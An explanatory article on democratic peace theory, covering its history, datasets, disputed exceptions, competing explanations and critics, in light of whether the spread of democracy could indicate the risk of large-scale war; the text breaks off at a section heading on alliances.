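# Democratic peace theory and the spread of democracy as an indicator of the risk of large-scale war

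## What the democratic peace claim says and how it is tested

Democratic peace theory holds that democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other. The political scientist Jack Levy called this pattern "as close as anything we have to an empirical law in international relations", and most researchers accept that it exists, whatever they think explains it. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a literature review from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, still counts it among the few law-like regularities in the field.

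Some writers on catastrophic risk have proposed using the spread of democracy as an indicator of the risk of large-scale war, meaning a war between major powers or one that could kill millions of people. Nobody can measure that risk directly, but researchers can measure roughly how many countries are democracies. If democracies don't fight each other, the number of democracies might track the risk. Whether this could work depends on what exactly democratic peace theory claims, and people mean quite different things by it.

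In this debate, "democracy" usually means constitutional democracy, a state whose rulers win office in contested elections and are constrained by law, rights and checks on their power. The idea of constraining rulers in these ways is older than the idea of choosing them in contested elections.

### Kant's republics

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens will hesitate to go to war if the constitution requires their consent, because they would have to fight, pay for the war themselves, repair the damage and then carry the debt. He thought a ruler who owns the state could decide on war for trivial reasons, because he would give up nothing by it, not even his hunting or his country houses.

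Kant called the constitution that produces this caution "republican" and carefully distinguished it from democracy. He thought that who holds sovereign power in a state (one person, a few, or everybody) mattered far less than how they use it. He called a government republican if it works through representatives and keeps the executive separate from the legislature, and despotic if the same people make the laws and carry them out. By "democracy" he meant a state in which everybody rules at once, which he thought was "necessarily a despotism" because nothing then protects a person who disagrees from the will of the majority. He even thought monarchies were more likely than democracies to reform themselves into republics.

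Steve Chan points out in *The democratic peace proposition* (2009) that a country can have either the rule of law or majority rule without the other. Victorian Britain gave its subjects considerable personal liberty without universal suffrage, while some present-day elected governments allow much less liberty. Counting the countries that hold elections therefore does not show how many are republics in Kant's sense.

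Kant's argument also differs from the modern theory in what it implies about war with non-republics. The burdens of war he lists fall on citizens whoever the enemy is, so his argument, taken at face value, implies that republics will be slow to fight anyone. Later researchers found a different pattern.

### Babst's count

Dean Babst, a criminologist at Wisconsin's state welfare department, ran the first statistical test of the claim. In *Elective Governments* (1964), he asked whether independent countries with freely elected governments had ever gone to war with each other. He took his list of wars from Quincy Wright's *A Study of War*, which included any war that involved more than 50,000 troops, and any that created or destroyed a state, transferred territory or changed a government.

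To count as elective, a government had to pass four tests:

- Voters chose the legislature at regular intervals from at least two options, and the legislature controlled lawmaking and the national finances.
- Either that legislature or the voters themselves chose the executive. A country failed if its king still picked the prime minister.
- The ballot was secret, and there was some freedom of speech and of the press.
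- The country was independent when the war began.

Wright's list has 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941, with 438 participating countries. Babst found no war on the list between two independent countries with elective governments.

Finding no wars between elected governments means little for most of the nineteenth century, when few such governments existed. Babst therefore turned to the two world wars, which had the most participants. In the First World War, 33 independent countries took part. They make 528 possible pairs, of which 72, or about 14 percent, were at war. Ten of the countries had elective governments, which makes 45 pairs. At the overall rate, one would expect about six of those pairs to be at war, but none were. In the Second World War, 52 countries made 1,326 pairs, of which 103 were at war. The 14 countries with elective governments made 91 pairs. One would expect about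 seven of those to be at war, but again none were. Both differences were statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

This test is weaker than it looks because it treats every pair as a separate chance for war, when alliances had already sorted most of the countries into camps. Babst's 136 peaceful pairs are therefore closer to two independent observations than to 136. Britain, for example, did not decide separately in 1914 not to attack Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Chan raises the same objection to the field in general. Britain fought Germany because Germany had invaded Belgium, and Germany invaded Belgium partly because it feared a war on two fronts, so it makes little sense to record the war as dozens of independent bilateral conflicts.

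Hardly anyone in the field noticed Babst's work at the time. According to James Lee Ray's *Does Democracy Cause Peace?* (1998), it escaped obscurity because two critics, Melvin Small and J. David Singer, set out to discredit it in 1976. They had regime data only for countries at war, so they could not compare how often democracies and autocracies fought. They instead compared how long and how bloody the wars were. In 1983 Michael Doyle classified the regimes of all the states in the standard list of wars, repeated the claim with more authority, and linked it to Kant.

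### Three claims under one name

Small and Singer also helped the theory by separating a claim about countries from a claim about pairs of countries. The first is now called the monadic claim, that democracies are more peaceful in general. The second is called the dyadic claim, that democracies are peaceful towards each other. A third, the systemic claim, is that a world with more democracies has less war.

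The dyadic claim has by far the most support. In his survey *Peace and Democracy* (2008), the leading peace researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch finds few if any clear cases of war between democracies since 1815. He reports that the pattern seems to hold even when the threshold for war is lowered from 1,000 battle deaths a year to 25.

Most studies do not support the monadic claim. They find that democracies have taken part in war about as often as other states over the whole period since the Napoleonic Wars, although Ray lists a number of papers from the 1990s that question this. This finding is compatible with the claim that democracies never fight each other. If both are true, democracies' wars must be against autocracies, and mixed pairs (one democracy, one autocracy) are the most war-prone.

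An indicator of war risk depends on the systemic claim, which researchers have studied least. Many writers have inferred it directly from the dyadic finding. That inference is unreliable because each new democracy forms mixed pairs with the remaining autocracies as well as democratic pairs with the existing democracies.

### How researchers build a test

Nearly all the evidence for the dyadic claim comes from one kind of table, in which each row is a pair of states (a dyad) in a given year. The researcher pairs every state that existed that year with every other, so a world of 190 states yields 17,955 rows per year. Each row contains the two states' democracy scores, whether they fought, and other factors that might matter, such as the distance between them, their wealth and their alliances. A 1989 study by Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali, which Ray describes, had 271,904 rows covering 1816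 to 1976.

Such a table makes it possible to answer the objection that Small and Singer could not answer. In an average year roughly 99 percent of all pairs are at peace, so peace between two democracies is unremarkable in itself. The test is whether the rows with joint democracy, where both states are democracies, contain fewer wars than the rate in the other rows would predict. Maoz and Abdolali found no wars in those rows, and the shortfall was statistically significant even though wars and democracies were both rare.

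Researchers usually take their record of wars from the Correlates of War Project, an academic catalogue of armed conflicts since 1816. *The COW Typology of War*, by Meredith Reid Sarkees, gives the project's definitions. A war is sustained combat between organized armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. It is an interstate war if recognized states fight on both sides, and a state counts as a participant if it loses 100 people or commits 1,000 armed personnel to active combat.

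Wars of this kind are too rare to provide much statistical evidence, so many researchers also count militarized disputes. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state explicitly threatened, displayed or used force short of war against another. These disputes provide many more observations, but they are somewhat less meaningful. Gleditsch notes that many disputes between democracies are over fishing rights, with a coast guard vessel on one side and trawlers on the other. Such incidents may be weak evidence about the risk of a world war.

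The data have other weaknesses:

- Colonial wars drop out of the interstate list, because the other side did not qualify as a state. Chan objects that this spares Britain and France a long list of nineteenth-century wars. (The omission flatters the monadic claim and leaves the dyadic one mostly alone.)
- A quick victory may never reach 1,000 deaths. Chan's examples include Grenada and Panama, where the absence of a "war" reflects how strong the United States was rather than how peaceful.
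- Disputes with many participants have to become pairs somehow. For 1993 to 2001 the project turned about 300 disputes into more than 500 pairs, and kept only those in which the two states acted directly against each other. For earlier years researchers must either do that work themselves or assume that everyone on one side confronted everyone on the other.
- There are plain mistakes. Gibler and Miller (2023), who built a rival dataset, report an "overwhelming number of errors" in the original dispute data.

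### Scoring democracy

The other half of each row is the democracy score. Researchers can choose among several democracy indexes, which score or classify every country's regime each year. Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022) compares seven of them. These five matter most here:

| Index | What it measures | Form of the score | Years | Who does the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Open, competitive choice of the executive; constraints on the executive; competitive participation | −10 to 10 | 1800–2018 | The project's own researchers |
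| V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) | Electoral democracy, with separate measures for liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy | 0 to 1 | From 1789 | Mostly outside country experts |
| Regimes of the World | Elections, plus rights and limits on the state | Four classes, from closed autocracy to liberal democracy | From 1789 | V-Dem's experts |
| Lexical Index | Easily observed features, such as whether several parties compete and who may vote | Ordered classes | From 1789 | The project's own researchers |
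| Freedom House | Political rights and civil liberties | Points, and free, partly free or not free | From 1972 | Country experts and staff |

The choice of democracy dataset depends largely on the years it covers. Freedom House begins too late for a study of the world wars. Polity, long the default choice, stops in 2018, so it cannot show current levels of democracy. V-Dem and the Lexical Index both run from the French Revolution to 2025. V-Dem draws on some 3,500 country experts, according to Our World in Data.

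Democracy indexes agree about Norway and North Korea but can disagree sharply about the nineteenth-century United States, which was involved in several of the disputed wars. The Lexical Index makes the source of this disagreement visible by separating democracies according to who could vote. Our World in Data lists separate classes for "exclusive" democracies with a restricted vote, "male" democracies in which men generally could vote, and "electoral" democracies in which women could too.

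A different problem with Polity is that it adds up several ratings, so two countries can reach the same total with quite different institutions, and no total clearly marks where democracy begins. Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez (2018), in *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace*, complain that virtually every test of the theory had used Polity and that almost all had used an arbitrary cutoff. They cite a count of 18 ways scholars had used Polity to separate democracies from other countries. Their own test used V-Dem's continuous scores without a cutoff. War between two countries was less likely the higher their average score and the smaller the gap between their scores, so the pattern does not seem to result from using Polity or from a lucky choice of cutoff.

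### Finland and the other disputed exceptions

The claim that democracies have *never* fought each other, though, requires a cutoff for what counts as a "democracy" and another for what counts as a "war". Finland in the Second World War shows how much the claim depends on those cutoffs.

The Estonian study *Miks demokraatia Soomet ei päästnud?* (2015) ("Why did democracy not save Finland?") calls the conflict between Britain and Finland in the Second World War a war between two democracies. Finland, a parliamentary democracy, was fighting the Soviet Union alongside Germany, while Britain was the Soviet Union's ally. According to the study, British bombers attacked Petsamo in northern Finland in July 1941, and that autumn British fighters based in Murmansk fought air battles and hit ground targets. Britain declared war on Finland on 6 December, after three months and fourteen War Cabinet meetings.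 The two countries signed a peace treaty in 1947.

The conflict between Finland and the Western democracies very probably doesn't count as a war under the rules of the Correlates of War Project. The project's *COW War Data, 1816 – 2007* includes a list of wars by pair of states. To be listed, each state must have lost at least 100 people in battle against the other or sent at least 1,000 troops into battle against it, whether or not war was declared. A few air raids would hardly reach either figure. Gleditsch writes that there was no fighting at all between Finland and the Western democracies, but the raid on Petsamo contradicts this.

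Babst could not exclude Finland on the ground that there was too little fighting, because his test counted a declaration of war as enough. He argued instead that Finland had lost its independence before December 1941, since German divisions were in the north of the country. This is hard to accept, because Babst himself admitted that Hitler left the Finns some independence of action. The two rules exclude the case for different reasons, so a researcher who accepted Babst's definition of war but rejected his view of Finland would have to count it as an exception to the democratic peace.

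Scholars make similar arguments about older wars. Babst excluded the War of 1812 because, although Britain had an elected parliament, the king dictated the choice of prime minister until about 1832. The Correlates of War data begin in 1816, so studies that use them do not cover this war. Spain also had an elected parliament when it fought the United States in 1898, but its monarchy had considerable executive power, and Gleditsch adds that American decision makers did not see Spain as a democracy. The American Civil War does not count because the South was not a recognized state.

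The 1999 war between India and Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir is a more recent case and harder to dismiss. Both countries had elected governments and nuclear weapons. Pakistan's army overthrew its government that October. If a dataset gives each country one score per year, and Pakistan's score for 1999 reflects the coup, the dataset records the spring and summer war as one between a democracy and an autocracy.

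Stricter definitions of democracy remove exceptions to the claim, but they also leave fewer cases to test it on. Ray suggests counting a state as democratic only if at least half of its adults may vote and power has passed peacefully from one party to another through an election. Women are about half of all adults, and by Chan's count only four countries had given them the vote before 1914. Applied literally, Ray's rule leaves almost no democracies in the nineteenth century, so peace among them is not evidence for the claim.

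The indicator does not require that democracies never fight each other. A handful of wars among many thousands of joint-democracy rows would still be a very low rate, and counting Finland or Spain as an exception would not change it much. Germany in 1914 is the possible exception that matters most for large-scale war, because if it was a democracy, the First World War is the theory's worst failure. Germany had an elected parliament, and some scholars have argued that it was largely democratic. Gleditsch and Babst both answer that the Emperor kept special powers over foreign and defence policy and over the choice of chancellor, and the standard indexes score Germany below its Western opponents.

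## The case that democracy itself keeps democracies from fighting

Leaving Germany off the list of democracies in 1914 because of the Emperor's powers assumes that democracy produces peace at least partly through who can take a country to war. Some theorists put more weight on what democrats believe about each other, or on how well a democracy can convince an opponent that its threats are serious.

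Any proposed mechanism has to explain why democracies fight autocracies but hardly ever fight each other. Maoz and Russett (1993), in *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986*, reject any explanation that covers only half of this pattern. An explanation must therefore show why its mechanism works better when both sides are democracies.

### Norms of compromise and mutual recognition

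In a democracy, a leader who loses an election gives up office, stays out of prison and can run again. Bruce Russett argued in *Grasping the Democratic Peace* (1993) that democracies carry these norms into foreign policy. Their leaders expect to bargain, and they expect the leaders of other democracies to do the same. When two democracies quarrel, neither has much reason to fear that the other will try to destroy it, so neither needs to arm in a hurry or strike first.

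Autocrats have usually learned different lessons from democratic leaders, since losing power at home may mean losing everything. Maoz and Russett assume that when a democracy and an autocracy are in conflict, both end up following the autocracy's harsher norms. A democracy that keeps offering compromises to an opponent who exploits them puts its own survival at risk, so it adopts the opponent's methods. According to the norms argument, this explains the wars that democracies do fight.

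Doyle's version adds a judgment about legitimacy. Liberals presume that a government resting on the consent of free citizens is just and deserves accommodation, and they presume the opposite of a government that coerces its people. These beliefs restrain a liberal state from fighting other liberal states, but they can also make it suspicious of autocracies, or even eager to convert them by force.

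John Owen argued in 1994 that peace between democracies depends on whether each side *sees* the other as a liberal democracy. As the Democracy Action Lab summarises the argument, citizens and elites trust states they perceive as liberal, and they use democratic institutions to hold back leaders who want to fight such states. During the American Civil War, for instance, the Emancipation Proclamation made the Union's cause look liberal, which made it much harder for a British government to intervene on the South's side. Owen's account can also accommodate the War of 1812 and the Spanish-American War, because in his view the two sides either did not see each other as liberal democracies or lacked genuinely liberal features.

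Whether people see a country as democratic may itself depend on their relations with it, though. Ido Oren pointed out in 1995 that leading American political scientists, including Woodrow Wilson, had once admired Imperial Germany as an advanced constitutional state. Americans revised this opinion as relations with Germany got worse. If people stop seeing a country as democratic because of conflict with it, their perception can't explain the absence of conflict. Perception also poses a problem for using the spread of democracy as an indicator, since no democracy index measures what governments think of each other.

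Covert action is the evidence that both the norms argument and Owen's have the most trouble explaining. The United States worked with Britain to bring down Iran's government in 1953, organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president in 1954, and spent years working against Salvador Allende in Chile before the army's coup of 1973. In *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003), probably the best-known attack on the theory's reasoning, Sebastian Rosato cites cases like these as evidence that democracies do not reliably trust or respect each other. He also cites colonial wars. Maoz and Russett accept that a democracy may drop its norms when its survival is at stake, but the peoples Britain and France conquered did not threaten either country's survival.

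Defenders can reasonably reply that none of these covert operations led to a war between the armies of two democracies, so the dyadic claim survives. The secrecy also suggests that officials in Washington expected an open attack on an elected government to cause them trouble at home. This supports the institutional arguments more than the normative one, because officials who shared the norm would not have ordered the operations. Michael Poznansky argued in 2015 that democracies intervene covertly against elected governments when they expect those governments to slide into autocracy. That fits Owen's account but makes it harder to refute, because almost any elected left-wing government looked like a future dictatorship to someone in Washington during the Cold War.

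### Institutions that make war hard to start

Modern institutional arguments are about how the hesitation Kant expected of citizens affects leaders' decisions. A democratic government that wants to fight has to win over the public, the legislature, the bureaucracy and important interest groups, which takes time and may fail. If both governments in a quarrel face these delays, diplomats have time to find a settlement before either side is ready for war. An autocracy faces fewer delays, so Maoz and Russett think that a democracy confronting an autocracy treats the situation as an emergency, which lets its leaders skip much of the normal process.

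Leaders sometimes go to war without seeking the legislature's approval, as Harry Truman did in 1950 when he sent American forces to Korea without asking Congress for a declaration of war. Maoz and Russett would expect this because the enemy was an autocracy, but it also shows that the need for approval restrains leaders only when politicians agree that there is no emergency.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offered a different institutional explanation in 1999, and it requires no goodwill or shared values at all. It starts from the idea that every leader needs the support of some group to stay in office:

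1. An autocrat needs only a small group, such as generals and party bosses, and can keep them loyal with money and privileges even after losing a war.
2. An elected leader needs the support of far too many people to buy them off one by one. The leader has to offer policies that benefit everybody, and victory in war is one of them.
3. Elected leaders therefore avoid wars they might lose. If they do fight, they put more of the country's resources into winning.
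4. A democracy is thus an unattractive opponent for another democracy. Each leader expects the other to fight hard, so both expect a costly war with an uncertain result, and both prefer to negotiate.

An autocrat has more reason than an elected leader to hold resources back from a war for supporters, so an autocracy is easier to beat than a democracy of the same size. This explains why elected leaders start fights with autocracies and not with each other. Under this explanation, however, a small democracy has little protection from a powerful one, which can expect to win with little effort, and Guatemala was in roughly that position.

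The argument implies that elected leaders should be especially keen to avoid a war between major powers, which is about as costly and uncertain as a war can be. But if such a war starts anyway, the same incentive leads them to commit everything they have. Leaders should also be less restrained if new weapons reduce the risk to their own soldiers.

Rosato doubts that elected leaders have more to fear from a bad war than autocrats do. Among leaders who lost wars or fought very costly ones, he found that autocrats ended up in exile, in prison or dead more often than elected leaders did, so autocrats should be at least as cautious. Branislav Slantchev, Anna Alexandrova and Erik Gartzke replied in 2005 that Rosato had looked only at wars that took place. Elected leaders who expected to be punished for such a war would have stayed out of it, so his comparison would miss their caution. They also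 objected that he treated a claim about probabilities as if a few contrary cases could refute it.

This reply seems right, but it does not show that elected leaders actually were more cautious. In a different reply the same year, Doyle argued that representative institutions, liberal norms and commercial interests keep the peace only in combination, so Rosato could not disprove the theory by finding that each fails alone. This may be true, but it makes the theory much harder to test.

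A more recent version of the institutional argument emphasises political competition. Benjamin Goldsmith and colleagues argued in 2017 that a strong opposition makes leaders think carefully about how they would justify a conflict to the public. As the Democracy Action Lab describes it, the moral and material case for attacking a fellow democracy is weak and easy to criticise, so leaders who face serious competition hesitate to start such a conflict. They can justify a conflict with a dictatorship more easily. If political competition is the main source of restraint, a country that still holds elections but has crippled its opposition may already have lost much of that restraint.

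### Testing norms against institutions

Stable democracies usually have both settled norms and strong institutions, which makes it hard to tell which of the two keeps them from fighting each other. Maoz and Russett tried to separate the two effects by looking for pairs of states that had only norms or only institutions.

They used data for 1946 to 1986 and kept only pairs of states that were neighbours (counting colonies) or that included a major power, since most other pairs have little to fight about and no means to fight. This left 36,162 rows, about 12 percent of the original table, which still contained roughly three quarters of all militarized disputes.

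They measured institutional constraints by adding up ratings for one-man rule, legal limits on the executive, federalism, and how much of economic and social life the government controlled. The scale partly separates constraint from democracy. France under de Gaulle counts as a democracy with low constraints, and King Hussein's Jordan in the 1950s as a fairly constrained non-democracy.

Norms are harder to measure, so Maoz and Russett tried several substitutes, namely the regime's age, the number of deaths from political violence or political execution over the previous five years, and the level of domestic conflict. To see which mattered more, they compared pairs of states with strong norms and weak constraints to pairs with weak norms and strong constraints. With executions as the measure, the strong-norms pairs had a dispute in 2.3 percent of years and the strong-constraints pairs in 5.7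 percent. With the regime's age as the measure, the gap was smaller, at 2.1 against 2.9 percent. Of 30 such comparisons, 16 significantly favoured norms and one significantly favoured constraints.

Most of the results favouring norms come from the comparisons for disputes. In those for war, only the measure of domestic conflict favoured norms, and neither regime age nor executions made a significant difference. Maoz and Russett conclude that norms help to stop disputes from arising, while institutional constraints stop them from escalating to war. Constraints may therefore matter more for an indicator of large-scale war than the overall count of results suggests.

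The measures used to stand in for norms are also rather poor. One is whether a government executes its opponents, but a government that doesn't may still be bad at compromising with other countries. Regime age has a worse problem, because a long-lived dictatorship scores well on it, and Maoz and Russett admit that it measures the durability of institutions more directly than the norms behind them.

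### How a threat becomes credible

The remaining arguments start from the question of why wars happen. War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each side knows its own willingness to fight better than the other does, and each has a reason to exaggerate that willingness. Democracy might help by making it easier to tell bluffs from real threats.

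James Fearon suggested in 1994 that democracy prevents war between democracies through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. In his model, these costs grow as a crisis escalates in public. Elections give citizens an easy way to punish a leader, so an elected leader who keeps escalating takes a bigger risk than an autocrat would, and the opponent has more reason to believe the threat. Kenneth Schultz added that an opposition party makes it harder for a government to exaggerate its willingness to fight, because the party has a strong incentive to tell voters when a war would be a mistake.

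The Fashoda crisis of 1898 shows how this could work. A small French expedition had occupied a fort on the upper Nile, in territory Britain wanted to control. The steps below follow the crisis game in Schultz's *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (1999), with invented numbers. Holding the territory is worth 1 to either country, conceding it is worth 0, and war is worth −1.5 to France.

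1. **Britain demands that the French leave.** France does not know whether Britain would really go to war over a remote fort. Suppose it puts the chance at 20 percent. Resisting then has an expected value of 0.2 × (−1.5) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.5, which is better than conceding.
2. **The British government commits itself in public.** It publishes the diplomatic correspondence and refuses to negotiate until the French withdraw. Retreat would now be humiliating at home. This changes what Britain would do if France resisted, because some governments that would have backed down for free would rather fight than pay the political price.
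3. **The opposition backs the government.** The Liberals could have attacked a reckless threat, and they had an interest in doing so. Leading Liberals, including the former prime minister Lord Rosebery, publicly support the demand instead.
4. **France revises its estimate.** If it now puts the chance of war at 80 percent, resisting is worth 0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −1. Conceding is better. With these numbers the switch happens at 40 percent.
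5. **France withdraws**, in early November. Information had also flowed the other way: the British could read in the newspapers how badly the Dreyfus affair had divided France.

Britain also had a much stronger navy, so France might well have backed down even if Britain had been an autocracy. The case therefore illustrates the mechanism but is only weak evidence for it.

Higher audience costs can also make war more likely, because they make it harder for a leader to back down if the target resists. In Schultz's model, the probability of war first rises with audience costs and then falls, reaching zero only when they are so high that nobody bluffs and no target resists.

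Schultz tested the idea by looking at how often other states resist a democracy's threats, because the two institutional arguments predict different results. If democracy mainly *constrains* leaders by making war politically risky, other states should doubt a democracy's threats and resist them more often. If it mainly *informs* other states, they should take the threats seriously and resist less often. He examined 1,654 militarized disputes from 1816 to 1980 and checked whether the target responded by threatening, displaying or using force.

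States targeted in a dispute resisted less often when the state that started it was a democracy. In a policy dispute between two neighbouring minor powers, the estimated chance of resistance was 34 percent if the initiator was a democracy and 43 percent if it was not. The initiator being a democracy made about as much difference as it being a major power. Schultz points out that both arguments could still be true, since democracy might give leaders more to lose from war and also reveal information.

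There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- The effect is clear only if one leaves out disputes that took place during the two world wars. When Schultz included them, it shrank and was no longer statistically significant. A signal that works badly during general war is not much help in containing one.
- Democracies may simply choose targets that are likely to give in. Schultz controlled for lasting differences between target countries, and the estimate shrank by about 30 percent (from −0.40 to −0.28). He considers this a modest change, but he could not rule out that democracies choose their moments better.
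- Militarized disputes are a rough record of threats. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued in 2012 that many of them contain no real coercive threat, and in data on explicit threats they found no advantage for democracies. Schultz had tried dropping the 27 percent of cases in which the initiator demanded no change, and his result held, but a demand for change is not the same thing as an explicit threat.
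- The effect did not depend on whether the target was itself a democracy.

If autocracies believe democratic threats too, credible signalling does not by itself explain why peace is special to pairs of democracies. The best answer is that two democracies can each tell what the other intends, while in a mixed pair the democracy still has to guess what the autocrat will do. This is plausible, but Schultz's test does not directly support it.

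It is also unclear why voters would punish a bluff. Schultz notes that bluffing is sometimes a good strategy, as poker players know. Fearon assumed that voters care about national honour. Others have suggested that voters see an empty threat as a sign of incompetence, although it isn't obvious why it should look worse than making no threat.

Historical evidence also gives little support to the idea of audience costs. In 2012, Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether the leader kept his word.

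In surveys, people say they disapprove of empty threats. An experiment in early 2023 found this disapproval in all seven democracies studied. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, found the same in a study of 5,375 adults in China. If people in both democracies and autocracies disapprove, the democratic advantage has to come from voters' power to remove a leader, which surveys do not measure.

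### What voters will support

Real democracies differ from autocracies in wealth, alliances and much else, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of democracy in historical data. Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers can invent a country and change only its regime.

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran survey experiments with samples of American and British adults. Respondents read about a country that was close to developing nuclear weapons. A random half read that it was a democracy and the rest that it was not, and all then said whether they would support a military strike. Among Americans, support for a strike was about 11 percentage points lower when the country was a democracy, and among Britons it was about 13 points lower. Respondents considered a nuclear-armed democracy less threatening and had stronger moral objections to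 attacking it. They did not expect the attack to have much worse consequences for their own country or to be more likely to fail. Among voters, this favours Doyle and Owen's explanations over the argument that democracies avoid fighting each other because they are hard to beat.

Johns and Davies, in *Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations?*, found a similar but modest preference in the same two countries. In a later experiment by Tomz and Weeks, the target's respect for human rights mattered more than whether it was a democracy. This result fits Kant's view that how a government rules matters more than who holds power.

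One objection is that the word "democracy" may make people think of other traits, such as race. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argue in *Separate but Unequal* (2025) that Americans assume a democracy is mostly white, and that this assumption explains much of their reluctance to attack it. Tomz and Weeks reanalysed the data in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (2025) and disagree. In the first of the two experiments, describing the target as a democracy lowered support for a strike by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when respondents were told nothing about the population's race, and by 0.25 points when they were told its race. The difference between the two effects was far from statistically significant. In an earlier survey, only 16 percent of respondents thought it likely that a democracy in such a scenario was majority white, compared with 6 percent for a non-democracy.

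Tomz and Weeks seem to have the stronger argument, though a larger follow-up survey leaves some doubt. In that survey, describing the target as nonwhite appeared to weaken the effect of democracy, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The effect also appears outside the rich West, although it is often smaller. In 2013, researchers asked 4,214 Brazilians and 5,744 Chinese whether "Country A" should attack a neighbour that was building a nuclear bomb. In Brazil, 32 percent supported attacking a democracy and nearly 40 percent supported attacking a non-democracy. In China, the figures were 50 and 53 percent. A second Chinese survey in 2015 found a gap of the same size, but it was not statistically significant. Approval by the United Nations had a much larger effect than democracy in both countries, raising Brazilian support for an attack by 12 to 17 points.

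In a large survey experiment in China, however, Bell and Quek (2018) found the same reluctance to attack democracies as in Western countries (*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*). If they are right, public opinion alone cannot explain the democratic peace, because it does not differ enough between democracies and autocracies. The explanation would also need institutions, because citizens everywhere may prefer not to attack democracies, but only elected leaders have to listen to them.

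The 2023 experiment in seven democracies also repeated the original nuclear scenario, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each country. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, Israel, Japan and the United States were significantly less willing to attack a democracy. The result in Nigeria was in the same direction but weaker. On average, the effect was about half as large as in the original study.

India was the exception, with respondents just as willing to attack a democracy as a non-democracy. They also expressed the weakest support for democratic norms of the seven samples, which may partly explain the result. The researchers suspect that experience with Pakistan is another reason, because Pakistan has had elected governments for long periods, during which many Indians still saw it as a threat.

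## The case that something other than democracy keeps the peace

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947. If Indians judge a neighbour mainly by whether it claims their land, the Indian survey result makes sense. Several critics of democratic peace theory make a similar argument about governments. Most of them accept that democracies rarely fight each other, but attribute this to something else, such as the balance of power, a common enemy, open markets or settled borders. In some versions, the same factor also explains why the countries became democracies. Statisticians call this a confounder, a factor that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect.

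### Democracies on the brink of war

In *Kant or Cant* (1994), Christopher Layne examined four crises in which two democracies nearly went to war, since the effects of democracy should have been easiest to see there. If shared norms kept the peace, leaders should have avoided threats, and the public should have objected to fighting a fellow democracy. If power and interest kept it, both sides should have prepared to fight, and the weaker one should have backed down.

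The Trent affair began in November 1861, when an American warship stopped a British mail steamer and seized two Confederate envoys. Britain demanded their release, sent thousands of troops to Canada and prepared its navy for war. Abraham Lincoln's government released the envoys at the end of December. Layne argues that Lincoln gave way because the Union could not fight Britain and the South at the same time.

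In the Venezuelan boundary dispute of 1895–96, President Grover Cleveland insisted that an arbitrator settle the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and he told Congress that the United States would resist if Britain took land that belonged to Venezuela. Britain refused arbitration at first but later agreed to it. Layne thinks Britain agreed because it had too many rivals elsewhere, including Germany, to risk a war in the Americas. He similarly attributes the French retreat at Fashoda to France's military weakness.

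Layne's last case is the most awkward for the norms argument, because one democracy sent its army into another. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, the country's industrial heartland, after Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. Germany was by then a parliamentary republic. It resisted with strikes rather than weapons, but it had little choice, because the peace treaty had left it with an army of only 100,000 men.

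According to the Democracy Action Lab, Layne also found very little evidence in public opinion or parliamentary debate of a norm against war between democracies. But John Owen, who also studied the Venezuelan crisis, thinks that each side's view of the other as a liberal state helped prevent war. Arthur Balfour, a senior British minister, said publicly that a war with the United States would have something of the horror of a civil war, but he also appealed to Anglo-Saxon kinship, so his speech is not clear evidence for either view.

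Layne makes a good case that norms did not settle these crises. However, he chose them because they came close to war, so they cannot explain why so few quarrels between democracies get that far. They also don't explain why all four ended without war, when many equally lopsided quarrels between other states led to war.

### A common enemy

Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa challenged the statistics. In two articles in 1995 and 1997, they split the years since 1816 into separate periods and left out the world wars. They found no evidence that, before 1914 or between the wars, democracies had fewer serious disputes with each other than other pairs of states did; the difference appeared only after 1945.

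Farber and Gowa concluded that the Cold War had produced the peace. The Soviet Union threatened most of the world's democracies at once, which gave them a strong reason to settle their quarrels with each other. As evidence of this common interest, they noted that far more democracies were allied with each other during the Cold War than before it. Maoz and Russett's test cannot rule out this explanation, because it covers only Cold War years.

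The finding for the years before 1914 is weak evidence against democratic peace theory, though, because there were so few democracies then that even a real effect could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. A common enemy also did not always keep the peace between anti-communist states when at least one of them was not a democracy. El Salvador and Honduras belonged to the same American-led alliance when they fought a war in 1969, and Argentina's military government was firmly anti-communist when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

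If a common enemy held the democracies together, the bond should weaken once the enemy is gone. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) generalize this idea in *Permanent Friends?*, arguing that similarity unites countries most when they face a powerful group of countries unlike them. On this view, a shared form of government does a great deal to unite democracies when they are few and weak and autocracies are strong, but less as democracies come to dominate the world.

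This would weaken the indicator, because each additional democracy would make peace among the others a little less reliable. But Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett corrected the analysis in 2013 and found instead that pairs of democracies became more peaceful as the share of democracies in the world grew after 1816. According to *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, a summary of their article, the original tests contained data errors and did not directly address the question.

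### Why controlling for alliances can mislead

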